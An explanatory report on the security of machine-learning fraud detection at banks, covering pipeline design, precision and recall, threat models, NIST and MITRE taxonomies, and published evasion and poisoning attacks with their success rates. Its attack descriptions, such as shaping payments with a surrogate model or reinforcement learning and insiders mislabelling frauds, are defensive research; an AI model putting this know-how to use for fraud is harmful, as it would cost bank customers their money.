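# Security of machine learning pipelines for fraud detection in finance

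## How a bank's fraud detector is built and retrained

Fraud detection in finance means finding the few payments, among all those a bank handles, that a criminal has made or has tricked a customer into making. Banks and payment firms do much of this with machine learning. A training program uses past payments labeled as fraud or legitimate to produce a model, which scores each new payment by how closely it resembles the past frauds. The model and a set of fixed, hand-written rules together make up the *fraud detector*, which accepts a transaction, blocks it or sends it for review.

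The detector is one part of a *pipeline*. The bank collects transactions and labels, trains a model on them, deploys the model (puts it into live use), scores payments with it, and later retrains it on the results. Security matters at every stage because someone can profit from a wrong score, and because many people and programs supply some part of the pipeline, including anyone who can submit a payment.

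### From payment order to score

Suppose a customer orders a €480 transfer on a Tuesday evening to a foreign account she has never paid before. The bank's record is short. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested fraud detectors on transfers from an Italian bank. Each record held little more than the amount, the time, the customer's identifier, the recipient's IBAN (international account number) and its country, and some details of the internet connection and online session.

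Raw fields like these are a poor guide to fraud. €480 is an unremarkable sum, and many legitimate customers pay foreign accounts on a Tuesday. To judge whether the payment is unusual for this customer, the bank needs her history. An *aggregated feature* is a model input that the bank computes from past transactions. Paladini and colleagues built each of theirs by choosing a field to group by, an operation (count, sum, mean or standard deviation) and a time window of between one hour and thirty days. For example, grouping by the recipient's IBAN and summing over thirty days gives the total that this customer has sent to this account in that time, which is zero for the €480 transfer.

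They started with 174 candidate features, raw and aggregated, and used a selection procedure to discard the weak ones. Twenty features survived in every detector they built, and 17 of those were aggregated. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone trying to deceive the detector can choose the amount and time of a transfer, but the bank computes the aggregates from the account's past use. To get a particular 30-day sum, someone has to make the payments that add up to it.

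The model turns the features into a score, say between 0 and 1. The bank then needs a *threshold*, the score above which it blocks or reviews a transaction. If the threshold is 0.80 and the €480 transfer scores 0.86, the bank blocks or reviews it.

Fixed rules can also stop a payment. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues) describes a system modelled on the one their industrial partner ran for payment cards. Its five layers of control are the payment terminal, blocking rules, scoring rules, the model, and human investigators. The real rules are confidential, so the paper gives realistic examples. One blocking rule denies any internet payment to an unsecured website. One scoring rule assigns a fraud score of 0.95 when the card's previous transaction took place on another continent less than an hour before. Investigators write these rules by hand and can add one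 the day they notice a new type of fraud, but they can change the model only by retraining it. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this arrangement by treating a transaction as genuine only if the rules and the model both accept it.

The order of the layers depends on how much time there is. For cards, the terminal checks and blocking rules run within milliseconds, before the payment goes through, according to *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook. The scoring rules and the model run shortly afterwards and can still block the card to prevent further fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a slightly different split, in which simple models also take part in the first decision, made within about a hundred milliseconds.

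Bank transfers leave less opportunity for later review, because blocking an account does not recover money that has already left it. The bank in the examples below therefore scores each transfer before releasing it.

### An illustrative bank, and how to measure its detector

Take a bank that handles 1,000,000 transfers a month. Of these, 2,000 are frauds, averaging €500 each. Its detector flags 90% of the frauds, and it also flags 0.5% of the legitimate transfers. These figures are invented, and they make the arithmetic easy:

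- Frauds caught: 2,000 × 0.90 = 1,800.
- False alarms: 998,000 × 0.005 = 4,990.
- Transfers flagged in all: 1,800 + 4,990 = 6,790.
- Money missed: 200 × €500 = €100,000 a month.

*Recall* is the share of frauds that the detector flags, here 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged transactions that are frauds, here 1,800 out of 6,790, or about 27%. So nearly three out of four customers whose transfer this bank holds up have done nothing wrong. Such low precision is expected when legitimate transfers outnumber frauds by 499 to 1, because even a tiny error rate on legitimate transfers produces more flags than a high detection rate on frauds.

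The more familiar measure, accuracy, is the share of all transactions that the detector classifies correctly. The bank's detector gets 1,800 frauds and 993,010 legitimate transfers right, for an accuracy of 99.48%. A program that accepted every transfer would be right about all 998,000 legitimate ones and wrong about every fraud, for an accuracy of 99.8%. It would score higher than the detector even though it would let through €1,000,000 of fraud a month instead of €100,000. Paladini and colleagues note the same problem in their own data, where frauds are about 1% of transfers and a model that labels every transfer legitimate is close to 99% accurate.

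Recall and precision both depend on where the bank sets the threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more frauds but also stops more honest customers. To judge the model independently of that choice, one can plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called *PR-AUC*, summarizes how well the model ranks frauds above legitimate payments. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds in the data, which is 0.002 at the illustrative bank.

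The six detectors that Paladini and colleagues built show why both kinds of measure are needed. Recall lay between 90% and 94% and precision between 12% and 21%. Two of the six, a logistic regression (a simple weighted sum of the features) and a model made of many small decision trees, had almost the same precision, 19.7%, and recall within about three points of each other at the threshold in use. But the logistic regression had a PR-AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for the tree model. The tree model ranked frauds far better over the whole range of thresholds, so a bank that wanted fewer false alarms would have had much more to gain from it. Precision was low for all six partly because the researchers picked their models by a cost measure in which one missed fraud counts as much as roughly a hundred false alarms.

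Aggregated features also improve the ranking. On a set of more than 30 million card transactions, Nguyen and colleagues trained a random forest (another model made of decision trees) first on raw fields alone and then with 13 aggregated features added. PR-AUC rose from 0.163 to 0.219.

The illustrative bank's fraud rate is a hundred times the rate reported for credit transfers in the European Economic Area, and its frauds are much smaller. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), counts about 1,166,000 fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, which is 0.002% of all credit transfers, with an average value of €2,155. The comparison is loose, since the bank's 2,000 frauds include the ones it stops, while the European figure covers what payment firms reported as fraudulent. But the difference in rates matters for precision.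 With 20 frauds among a million transfers, and the same recall and false-alarm rate, the detector would catch 18 frauds and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so precision would fall from 27% to about 0.4%.

The invented bank's false-positive rate is also optimistic. It flags 0.5% of legitimate transfers, while the six detectors in the Italian experiment flagged between 4.4% and 9.4%. At those rates, the bank would stop between 44,000 and 93,000 legitimate payments a month. Its figures are useful for following a change through the pipeline and seeing its consequences, but they don't forecast results at a real institution.

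### Why investigators see only flagged cases

The €480 transfer, which scored 0.86, goes to an investigator, who opens the case, calls the customer and records a label. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators who confirm a fraud on a card usually check the card's other recent transactions too, so a single alert can produce several labels. Some newer systems skip the investigator for very high scores and ask the cardholder directly, for instance by text message. The Fraud Detection Handbook recommends caution with this because it can make customers lose trust in the bank.

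The bank doesn't call about low-scoring transfers because reviewing every transfer would cost too much. If a review takes five minutes (again an invented figure), the illustrative bank's 6,790 flagged transfers take about 570 hours a month, which is work for three or four people. Reviewing all one million transfers would take more than 83,000 hours, or some 500 people. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues include this limit in their formal model by defining the day's alerts as the *k* riskiest transactions, where *k* is the number that investigators can check. Staffing therefore determines the score threshold. Precision also matters, because investigators who see too many false alarms may start to ignore alerts.

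The detector protects a customer only when it flags the fraudulent transaction. A fraud that scores below the threshold goes through, and the bank usually learns of it only if the victim complains.

### Why labels come late

*Label delay* is the time between a transaction and the discovery that it was fraudulent. The bank gets its labels in three ways, which differ greatly in speed. The fastest is an investigator's verdict on a flagged payment. A customer's complaint comes only once the customer reads the statement, and then has to go through an administrative procedure. The bank labels any other payment genuine by default if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month, and then adds it to the training data.

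Nguyen and colleagues measured the delay between a card's first fraud and its blocking on a working card system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. The large majority were blocked within a week to ten days, and cardholders reported some frauds weeks after the payment. The delay is expensive because the card stays in use. More than 90% of the cards had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had three or more.

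These figures are for cards, and transfer fraud may well take longer to be reported. According to the EBA and ECB, 71% of fraudulent credit transfers by number in 2024 were payments that a fraudster had manipulated the payer into making, up from 55% the year before. These victims ordered the payment themselves and recognise it on their statements, so they can't report the fraud until they realise they were deceived.

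Of the 200 frauds that the illustrative bank misses each month, customers will report some, and the rest will keep the default label and enter the training data as legitimate payments. The next model then learns to classify similar payments as legitimate. This happens even if no attacker tampers with the data, but an attacker who understands the process can exploit it.

### Why the bank retrains so often

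A model that is never retrained gets worse because customers change their habits and fraudsters change their methods, partly in response to the detector. This shift in the data is called *concept drift*. In the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the operator usually retrains the model once a day, after the day's investigations have produced enough new labels. Paladini and colleagues tried retraining every week and every two weeks, and gave recent transfers more weight than old ones. The weight decayed exponentially with a time constant of half a year, so a six-month-old transfer counted a little more than a third as much as a new one. The illustrative bank retrains weekly.

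Late labels make frequent retraining difficult. When the illustrative bank trains a new model, investigators have labelled at most 6,790 of the past month's million transfers, or 0.7%, not counting any further payments they checked in the process. Customers' complaints add a few more. The bank must either train on month-old data with nearly complete labels or rely on a small recent sample.

The recent sample is also skewed, because it consists of payments that the previous detector already suspected. If fraudsters find a pattern that the current model scores low, those payments trigger no alerts and investigators don't review them. The next model then has no recent labels for learning the pattern until complaints arrive. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one model on investigators' verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then combine the two scores. They tested this approach on more than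 75 million online card transactions from three years and found it particularly effective. It makes better use of the existing labels, but neither model can learn to recognize a fraud from payments that nobody flags or reports.

### The software and its commands

Each of these steps runs on software, and most banks of any size have some version of the following parts:

- The *feature store* is a database that holds the aggregated features, so that training and live scoring use the same values.
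- The *training job* is a program that reads features and labels, fits a model and saves it as a file or a set of files.
- The *model registry* is the catalogue of saved models. It records each version and marks the one approved for use.
- The *scoring service* loads the approved model, receives each new payment and returns a score.
- The *scheduler* starts other programs at set times, for instance the training job every Sunday night.

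Engineers usually operate these parts through a *command-line interface*, a tool that people control with typed or scripted commands whose arguments set what it does. With an invented tool called `bankml`, the weekly training could look like this:

```
bankml train --features weekly --labels-until 2026-10-31 --save-as candidate-47
```

The first word names the tool and the second the action. The arguments after the dashes tell it to use the weekly set of features, to ignore labels for transfers made after 31 October, and to save the result under the name candidate-47. A second command puts that model into live use:

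```
bankml deploy --model candidate-47 --service transfer-scoring --threshold 0.80
```

People seldom type either line by hand. Both are in a script that the scheduler runs with whatever permissions the bank has given it. The second line sets which model scores a million transfers a month and how high a score must be before anyone reviews the transfer. Changing one argument from 0.80 to 0.99 would leave the model unchanged but let most frauds through if few of them score that high.

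### The attack surface

The *attack surface* of a system is every point where someone can feed it input or change it. For a fraud detector, the most visible point is the payment form, which is also the only one open to the general public. The others are inside the bank or at its suppliers, and people or programs write to each of them as part of their normal work. The following list gives these points by pipeline stage.

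| Stage | Who normally writes to it | What a change there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment order (raw fields) | Customers, and anyone using their accounts | Make a fraud resemble an ordinary payment |
| Feature store | Data engineers and their scheduled programs | Give a new recipient a false history, or distort scores for many customers at once |
| Fixed rules and threshold | Investigators and fraud analysts | Let a type of payment through, or stop so many that reviewers cannot keep up |
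| Review and labels | Investigators, customers who complain, and the default rule after a month | Teach the next model that certain frauds are legitimate |
| Training job | Data scientists, engineers and the scheduler | Train on the wrong data, with the wrong settings or with altered code |
| Model registry | The training job, and staff who approve models | Replace the approved model; with some file formats, run code when the scoring service loads it |
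| Scoring service | Engineers and deployment scripts | Put a wrong or outdated model into use, or stop scoring altogether |
| Scheduler | Platform engineers | Skip a retraining, or run a different command with the same permissions |

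## Who attacks a fraud detector, and what they know and control

Every part of the attack surface is open to somebody, but few people can reach more than one or two parts. A *threat model* describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. A bank needs one to judge whether its detector is secure, because a detector that stops a thief with one stolen card may do nothing against an engineer who can change the threshold.

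*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) presented an early threat model that covered the whole data pipeline as well as the learning algorithm. One of its examples is a network intrusion detection model. Someone who can only listen to the traffic and an insider who can read the model face the same attack surface, but the insider is the stronger attacker because they know more.

Researchers usually classify attackers' goals by the property of the system that the attack violates. An attack on *integrity* makes the detector give a wrong answer that suits the attacker, such as accepting a fraudulent transaction. An attack on *availability* makes the detector useless to everyone, for example by causing more false alarms than investigators can handle. An attack on *privacy* extracts customers' data or details of the model. Paladini and colleagues assume an attacker who wants money and therefore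 attacks integrity. This attacker defrauds particular customers but doesn't choose them in advance. The victims are whoever fell for a fake website or installed malicious software.

### Six things an attacker might know

Paladini and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into six items and define three cases by how much of each item the attacker knows. The last column of the table adds the attacker that Lunghi and colleagues assume in *FRAUD-RLA*, their study of payment cards.

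| Item | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box | *FRAUD-RLA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features the model uses | None | Full | Full | How the bank computes them |
| Learning algorithm | None | None | Full | General characteristics |
| Parameters and settings | None | None | Full | None |
| Training data | None | None | Full | None |
| Victims' past transactions | Some | Some | Full | None |
| Update schedule | None | Full | Full | Not specified |

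The black-box attacker has more data and knowledge than the name suggests. This attacker has some of the victims' past payments and a set of real bank transfers from elsewhere, and uses the transfers to train a *surrogate model*, which imitates the bank's model so that the attacker can test payments in advance. Paladini and colleagues concede that such transfer data is hard to get because banks don't publish it. Although the black-box attacker is defined as knowing nothing about the features, in the simulation the attacker computes aggregated features the same way the bank does. The attacker has to guess only the retraining schedule, the weight the bank gives to older transactions, and which kind of model to imitate. The results for this case are therefore weak evidence of what a stranger with only a stolen password could do.

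In all three cases, the attacker can submit any number of transfers in a victim's name or redirect a transfer the victim is making, and can set the amount and time but not the aggregated features or the labels.

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues write a transaction as x = (x_c, x_k, x_u), where x_c is the features the attacker controls, x_k those the attacker knows but can't change, and x_u those the attacker can't see. A thief with a stolen card controls the amount, knows the card number but can't change it, and can't see the card's payment history. The detector scores all three groups together, so the thief chooses an amount without knowing the history the detector will compare it with.

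This attacker knows how the bank computes its features but not their values. For the €480 transfer, the attacker would know that the bank adds up thirty days of payments to the recipient, but not whether this customer's total is zero or €3,000. This is almost the reverse of the black-box case above, in which the attacker has the histories but, at least officially, not the features.

### Can fraudsters read their victims' histories?

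The two groups disagree about whether an attacker can see past payments. Paladini and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker can infect the victim's device with a banking trojan, malware that steals financial information and can submit payments. Lunghi and colleagues argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that infecting a device is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, so attacks that depend on it can't be repeated often enough to threaten the system as a whole. They add that many card detectors also aggregate payments by terminal (the shop's card reader or online checkout), and a trojan on the customer's phone can't read a shop's history. They also cite earlier research in which most fraudsters' first payment with a newly stolen card seemed unaffected by the cardholder's habits.

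How much an attacker knows about a customer's past payments depends largely on the type of payment. Someone who makes a fraudulent transfer from an online account has to get into the account first, and online banking normally shows past payments to anyone logged in. This attack doesn't need many victims to be worthwhile, and the experiment by Paladini and colleagues used thirty. A card thief may hold a large batch of card numbers but know almost nothing about any one cardholder. So a bank that scores transfers should assume that the attacker can see the customer's history, while a card issuer has better reason to treat it as hidden.

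Neither model fits frauds in which a criminal persuades the customer to pay, although these make up most fraudulent credit transfers in Europe. The criminal may never see the account but can ask the customer about it, and the payment comes from the customer's own device and login.

### Should a bank assume that the attacker knows everything?

A common principle in computer security, "no security through obscurity", holds that a defender should expect every secret to leak and build a system that stays safe anyway. Lunghi and colleagues state this principle in *FRAUD-RLA* and then relax it. They argue that a skilled attacker could in theory obtain any fact about a fraud detector, but that doing so on a large scale would take too many resources, and that the model's parameters keep changing. Paladini and colleagues consider the white-box case "hardly achievable" against a bank's defences and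 include it to estimate the worst possible loss.

Their experiment also shows that keeping the model secret partly protects a bank. The detectors missed the white-box attacks but caught between 55% and 91% of the attacks made with less knowledge, though often only after weeks of theft.

Preparing for an all-knowing attacker also has a drawback, because defences that make a model harder to fool tend to make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In their 2023 paper on real-world fraud detection, Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank may lose accuracy to guard against an attack that never comes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) lists fraud models among those that attackers could subvert, but disputes the standard advice to use *robust* models, which an outsider can't reliably steer.

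It seems more useful to apply the principle to each item of knowledge separately. A bank should assume that attackers know its features and choice of algorithm, because these change slowly and dozens of people may know them, including employees who later leave. The illustrative bank replaces its model's parameters every week, so a stolen copy soon goes out of date. An old copy of the training data may remain useful for longer. According to *FRAUD-RLA*, an attacker can train a surrogate on old data, or on another institution's, if the patterns in it are similar enough.

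An attacker with full knowledge of a fraud detector usually has other powers too. Anyone who can read the current model, the training data and the retraining schedule is probably inside the bank or has broken into it, and may well be able to change some of these things. An intruder who can run the deployment command can simply raise the threshold instead of calculating which payments will score below it. The white-box case is a good stress test for a model, but it omits the most direct attack available to such an intruder.

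### Five attackers and the access each needs

The *fraudster who submits payments* needs a stolen card, a hijacked account or a customer who believes their story. Their main method is *evasion*, which means shaping an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The only feedback they get is whether the payment goes through. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call an attack that relies on such feedback *decision-based*. In a *score-based* attack, the attacker also sees how confident the model is. They report that recent decision-based methods can fool a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to send to an image classifier on a public website. In payments, every query is a real transaction, as *FRAUD-RLA* stresses, and a failed one can get the card blocked. A fraudster probing a detector this way would need many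 cards and would lose some of them.

Fraudsters can also contribute to *poisoning*, the corruption of the data or labels from which a model learns, because unreported frauds are labelled legitimate by default. In a 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom works for the payment firm Worldline, doubt that this matters much. They argue that even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly submit enough payments to shift a production model, because it learns from so many transactions. Paladini and colleagues consider a narrower attack that changes the model's output only for particular victims.

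A *merchant or business partner who receives decisions* gets the same feedback without paying for it. A large online shop sees thousands of its customers' payments accepted or refused each day. It also knows its own terminal's history, which *FRAUD-RLA* assumes the attacker can't see. If the payment firm returns a risk score with each decision, the merchant has what a score-based attack requires. A dishonest merchant, or a thief who breaks into an honest one's records, could use this data to train a surrogate.

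An *insider with write access* might be an investigator who records verdicts, an analyst who edits rules or a data engineer who maintains the feature store. Paladini and colleagues rule out label tampering because the bank assigns the labels. This is reasonable for an outside attacker, but an insider may be the one assigning them. An insider could label an accomplice's frauds as legitimate, or plant a *backdoor*, an association that makes the model err when a chosen pattern appears and behave normally otherwise. A backdoor attack requires both corrupting the training and submitting payments that contain the pattern, which an insider and an outside fraudster can do together.

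The *supplier of software or data* can attack a bank without logging in to its systems. The bank may load the supplier's library in its training job, buy a list of suspicious internet addresses or a ready-made model, or pay a cloud company to train a model. The supplier may itself be a victim if someone else has tampered with its product.

Finally, an *intruder holding a pipeline credential* has stolen a password, key or access token belonging to an employee or to a program such as the scheduler. The intruder can do whatever the credential permits. Read-only access to the feature store reveals customers' histories, while permission to train and deploy models lets the intruder decide which payments the bank accepts as genuine.

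### Where these attackers fit in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for NIST, the US standards institute, whose website still listed the March 2025 edition as the latest in December 2026. The taxonomy describes an attacker by up to six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the inputs to a deployed model, control of the source code, query access, and a "label limit". The label limit is actually a restriction on attackers who can add training examples but can't choose their labels.

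| Attacker | Closest NIST capabilities | Typical attack and its NIST number |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Input control, queries, training data with a label limit | Black-box evasion (.025), clean-label poisoning (.012) |
| Merchant or partner | Queries | Model extraction (.031) |
| Insider | Training data control, sometimes code or model control | Targeted poisoning (.024), backdoor poisoning (.023) |
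| Supplier | Source code or model control | Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) |
| Intruder | Depends on the credential, up to model and code control | Model poisoning (.026), and attacks outside the taxonomy |

*Clean-label poisoning*, in the first row, is NIST's term for poisoning by an attacker who cannot control the training labels. The taxonomy also defines gray-box attacks more loosely than Paladini and colleagues do. In one common version, the attacker knows how the raw data becomes features and has data similar to the training set. Vassilev and colleagues list finance among the fields where knowledge of the features matters, because models there rarely work on raw inputs.

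The intruder fits the NIST categories least well, because Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the platforms that run a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. Their classification covers an intruder who replaces the model with a corrupted one, but not how the intruder steals the credential or runs the command to deploy it. A bank that built its threat model from these categories alone would have no entry for an intruder who changes the detector's threshold.

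### MITRE's catalogues of attacks and frauds

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS that is closer to the daily work of a security team. It lists *tactics* (an attacker's aims at each step), *techniques* (the ways of achieving them), countermeasures and case studies. One entry covers the surrogate model, which ATLAS calls a proxy model. The entry is numbered AML.T0005 in the copy of ATLAS data kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

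ATLAS changes quickly. Version 5.0.0 had 66 techniques, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and by November 2025 there were 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered are among the contributors, but much of the recent growth concerns language models and AI agents, which have little to do with scoring payments.

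MITRE now grades each technique in its catalogue by the evidence that it works. The grade "feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Higher grades require stronger evidence. A bank can filter the catalogue by grade to separate established threats from emerging ones.

In April 2026 MITRE also released the Fight Fraud Framework, or F3, a separate catalogue of what fraudsters do. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) says that fraud and security analysts derived it from real incidents. F3 takes five tactics from MITRE's general catalogue of cyberattacks, such as gaining initial access and avoiding detection, and adds two of its own. *Positioning* is what fraudsters do after getting in to prepare for the fraud, such as collecting or manipulating data. Making payments in advance to give a new recipient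 a plausible history would also count. *Monetization* is how fraudsters turn what they stole into money they can use. A bank needs F3 to understand the fraud itself and ATLAS to understand attacks on the model.

### What has happened at real institutions

*Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in banking sector*, a 2024 paper by Kovačević, Radenković and Nikolić, reports as fact a poisoning attack on a bank's fraud model, in which attackers manipulated the training data and the system then approved fraudulent payments. This would be an important case if true, but the paper doesn't name the institution, the country, the year or the amount lost.

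The claim appears twice in almost the same words, neither time with its own citation. It first follows a list of attack types that Kovačević and colleagues credit to a 2024 article by Koball and others in the magazine *Computer*, and later directly follows a scenario they describe as hypothetical. The *Computer* article may be the origin, but Kovačević and colleagues don't attribute the incident to it or to any other source. Without a source that identifies an incident, there is no good basis for citing the claim as a recorded one.

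Attacks on neighbouring systems are better documented. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to check applicants for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some using masks or deepfakes. In 2022, US prosecutors described a man who had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These were evasion attacks for money, but they targeted a face-recognition model.

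The same taxonomy reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. Fraudsters may likewise try simple variations until one works.

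*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom only about seven worked in finance or insurance. Twenty-four said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but when asked for details only five described an attack on machine learning. Three of these were evasion, including two cases involving self-driving cars that the respondents doubted were deliberate. The other two were poisoning, one of them described too vaguely to interpret. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the five was identifiably an attack on a bank's fraud detector, but the labellers' case shows that an insider may corrupt a model for reasons other than theft. Another respondent described apparent poisoning that turned out to be a badly configured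 filter.

The direct evidence about fraud detectors comes from experiments. Paladini and colleagues attacked detectors they had built themselves, using real bank transfers with artificial frauds added. Lunghi and colleagues tested the *FRAUD-RLA* attack on two detection systems with real and synthetic data. Neither group attacked a live bank, so both attacks would rank as "feasible" on MITRE's scale. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues also say that real fraudsters make sophisticated attempts to fool detectors and sometimes succeed. They may well be right, since one co-author is at a payment firm, but they don't give an example.

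The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that evasion is rare. The illustrative bank records the amount and recipient of each missed fraud that customers report, but it can't tell from those records whether the fraudster chose €480 to stay below the threshold or because the account held no more. Insiders and intruders are easier to recognise after the fact, provided that the bank logs who changed a label, a rule or a model. Even then, the bank may have good reasons not to disclose the incident.

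## Evasion: fraud shaped to look like ordinary payments

Evasion means deliberately shaping an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. A thief who could transfer €3,000 from a customer's account but takes only €300, because larger transfers kept failing, has evaded the detector, if crudely. If the thief took €300 because the account held no more than that, the detector missed a fraud, but the thief did not evade it.

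A bank's records don't show whether a fraud got through because someone shaped it to look ordinary or because the detector would have missed it anyway, so experiments have to measure evasion by comparison. Every detector misses some ordinary frauds, and the illustrative bank misses 10% of them. If 12% of shaped frauds got past it, the shaping would have achieved very little. If 60% did, the shaping would account for most of the loss. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same detector misses ordinary frauds.

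Keeping each payment small also forces the thief to make more of them. Stealing €3,000 in payments of €300 takes ten payments, and each one raises the count and sum of recent payments to the same recipient, which the detector uses as aggregated features.

### Why attacks on image classifiers fit payments badly

Most research on evasion concerns images. In the standard method, the attacker computes the model's *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error until the label changes. The result is always a possible input, because any grid of pixel values is an image.

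An attacker can submit only raw payments, and there may be none that produce the features an attack calls for. Suppose the 30-day features for a recipient show three payments totalling €600. A gradient attack might lower the count to zero and leave the sum at €600, but no series of real payments produces that pair. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the main practical obstacle.

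They also tested image methods without this obstacle, assuming an insider could write altered features directly into the bank's system. They used three such methods to alter frauds so that a neural network would accept them, then tested the altered frauds on a random forest trained on the same data. The simplest gradient method evaded the neural network 99.3% of the time but the random forest only 16.1%. The other two did no better against the random forest, and they made large changes to the features.

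Fraudsters also can't test their attacks as freely as people attacking image models can. Many image attacks send the model one altered picture after another, adjusting each according to the model's response to the last, and only the final picture has to work. For a fraudster, every test is a real payment. Lunghi and colleagues add in *FRAUD-RLA* that image attacks start afresh with every picture, so a fraudster who used them would have to run as many tests again for every new card. These attacks also assume that the attacker can see the whole input, which a card thief can't.

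Fraudsters have one advantage over attackers who alter images to fool a classifier. An altered image has to look normal to a person, which keeps the changes small, but a fraudster can change a payment's amount and time as much as they like because investigators never look at payments that the detector scores as safe.

### Attacking through an imitation of the bank's model

Carminati and colleagues designed an attack that works only with raw payments. The attacker trains a surrogate model on bank transfers from another source and obtains a month of the victim's past payments. They then create candidate payments, compute the features the bank would compute, and submit only the payments that the surrogate classifies as legitimate.

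The experiment used two sets of real transfers from one banking group, about a million in all, with artificial frauds that bank experts helped design. The surrogate was a random forest trained on transfers from 2012 and 2013. The targets were six detectors trained on later transfers, each of which flagged the riskiest 1% of payments. One was BankSealer, a system the bank used. The attacker tried three plans: 20 payments per victim of €2,500 each, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000.

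The table gives the results for an attacker who didn't know the target's features or algorithm. The ranges cover the three plans. The last column is the share of victims for whom the detector flagged at least one of the thief's payments.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Shaped frauds missed | Victims with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 6.4% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
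| Active learning (random forest plus anomaly scores) | 10.3% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 88.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

Carminati and colleagues report misses on ordinary frauds separately from misses on frauds shaped to evade detection. BankSealer missed nearly nine in ten ordinary frauds in their validation data, where they had kept the bank's own settings, which mainly treated payments from abroad as suspicious. Its poor result under attack is therefore almost no evidence about evasion. The random forest is the clearest example of a good detector defeated by shaped fraud, as its misses rose from under 4% to about 60%. It still limited the damage. With the €15,000 plan, the attacker stole €8.1 million from customers protected by the random forest, compared with €16.2 million from those protected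 by logistic regression.

More knowledge of the detection system helped the attacker surprisingly little unless it was complete. An attacker who knew exactly how the bank computed its features still evaded the neural network 85–93% of the time. An attacker with a perfect copy of the detector was never caught. However, this attacker stole slightly less from customers protected by the random forest, €7.7 million on the €15,000 plan, because using the copy to screen candidate payments ruled out more of them.

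These losses are hard to generalize to a working bank because the frauds were artificial, the surrogate's training data came from the same bank as the target's, and the attacker had to obtain that data. Carminati and colleagues consider the attack unattractive for a real criminal because the random forest eventually raised an alert so often.

### Learning from accepted and refused payments

A card thief usually doesn't have a bank dataset or the cardholder's history. The FRAUD-RLA attack needs neither, because it learns from whether each payment goes through. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour based on a reward. Each round, the program receives the known fields it can't change, chooses values for the fields it controls and submits the payment. The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it refuses.

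The program keeps a probability distribution over the payment fields it controls, draws each payment from it, and shifts it toward values that have worked. It also learns which fields should vary together, since a purchase in a luxury shop usually goes with a larger amount. The program uses early payments to explore, then increasingly relies on what it has found. This balance matters because a thief has a limited number of cards and wants to start earning before they run out.

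Lunghi and colleagues compared the program with *mimicry*, in which the attacker imitates a sample of genuine payments and never learns from the outcome. Each target combined a fixed rule that rejected extreme values with either a random forest or a neural network. The table shows success rates in two of the harder settings. In the simulated data, the attacker couldn't see any feature based on the history of the card or the shop. In the real card data, the attacker controlled a quarter of the features, could see another quarter and knew nothing about the rest.

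| Target | Ordinary frauds missed by the model | Mimicry | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, simulated data | 18% | 26% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, simulated data | 19% | 33% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random forest, real data | 9% | 34% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Neural network, real data | 10% | 26% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

The two models caught ordinary frauds equally well, but the neural network did far worse under attack. The random forest did much better, and with both histories hidden it let through only slightly more shaped frauds than ordinary ones. In that setting, about 228 of the thief's first 300 payments would fail against the random forest, compared with about 60 against the neural network. The thief could lose a card with each failure.

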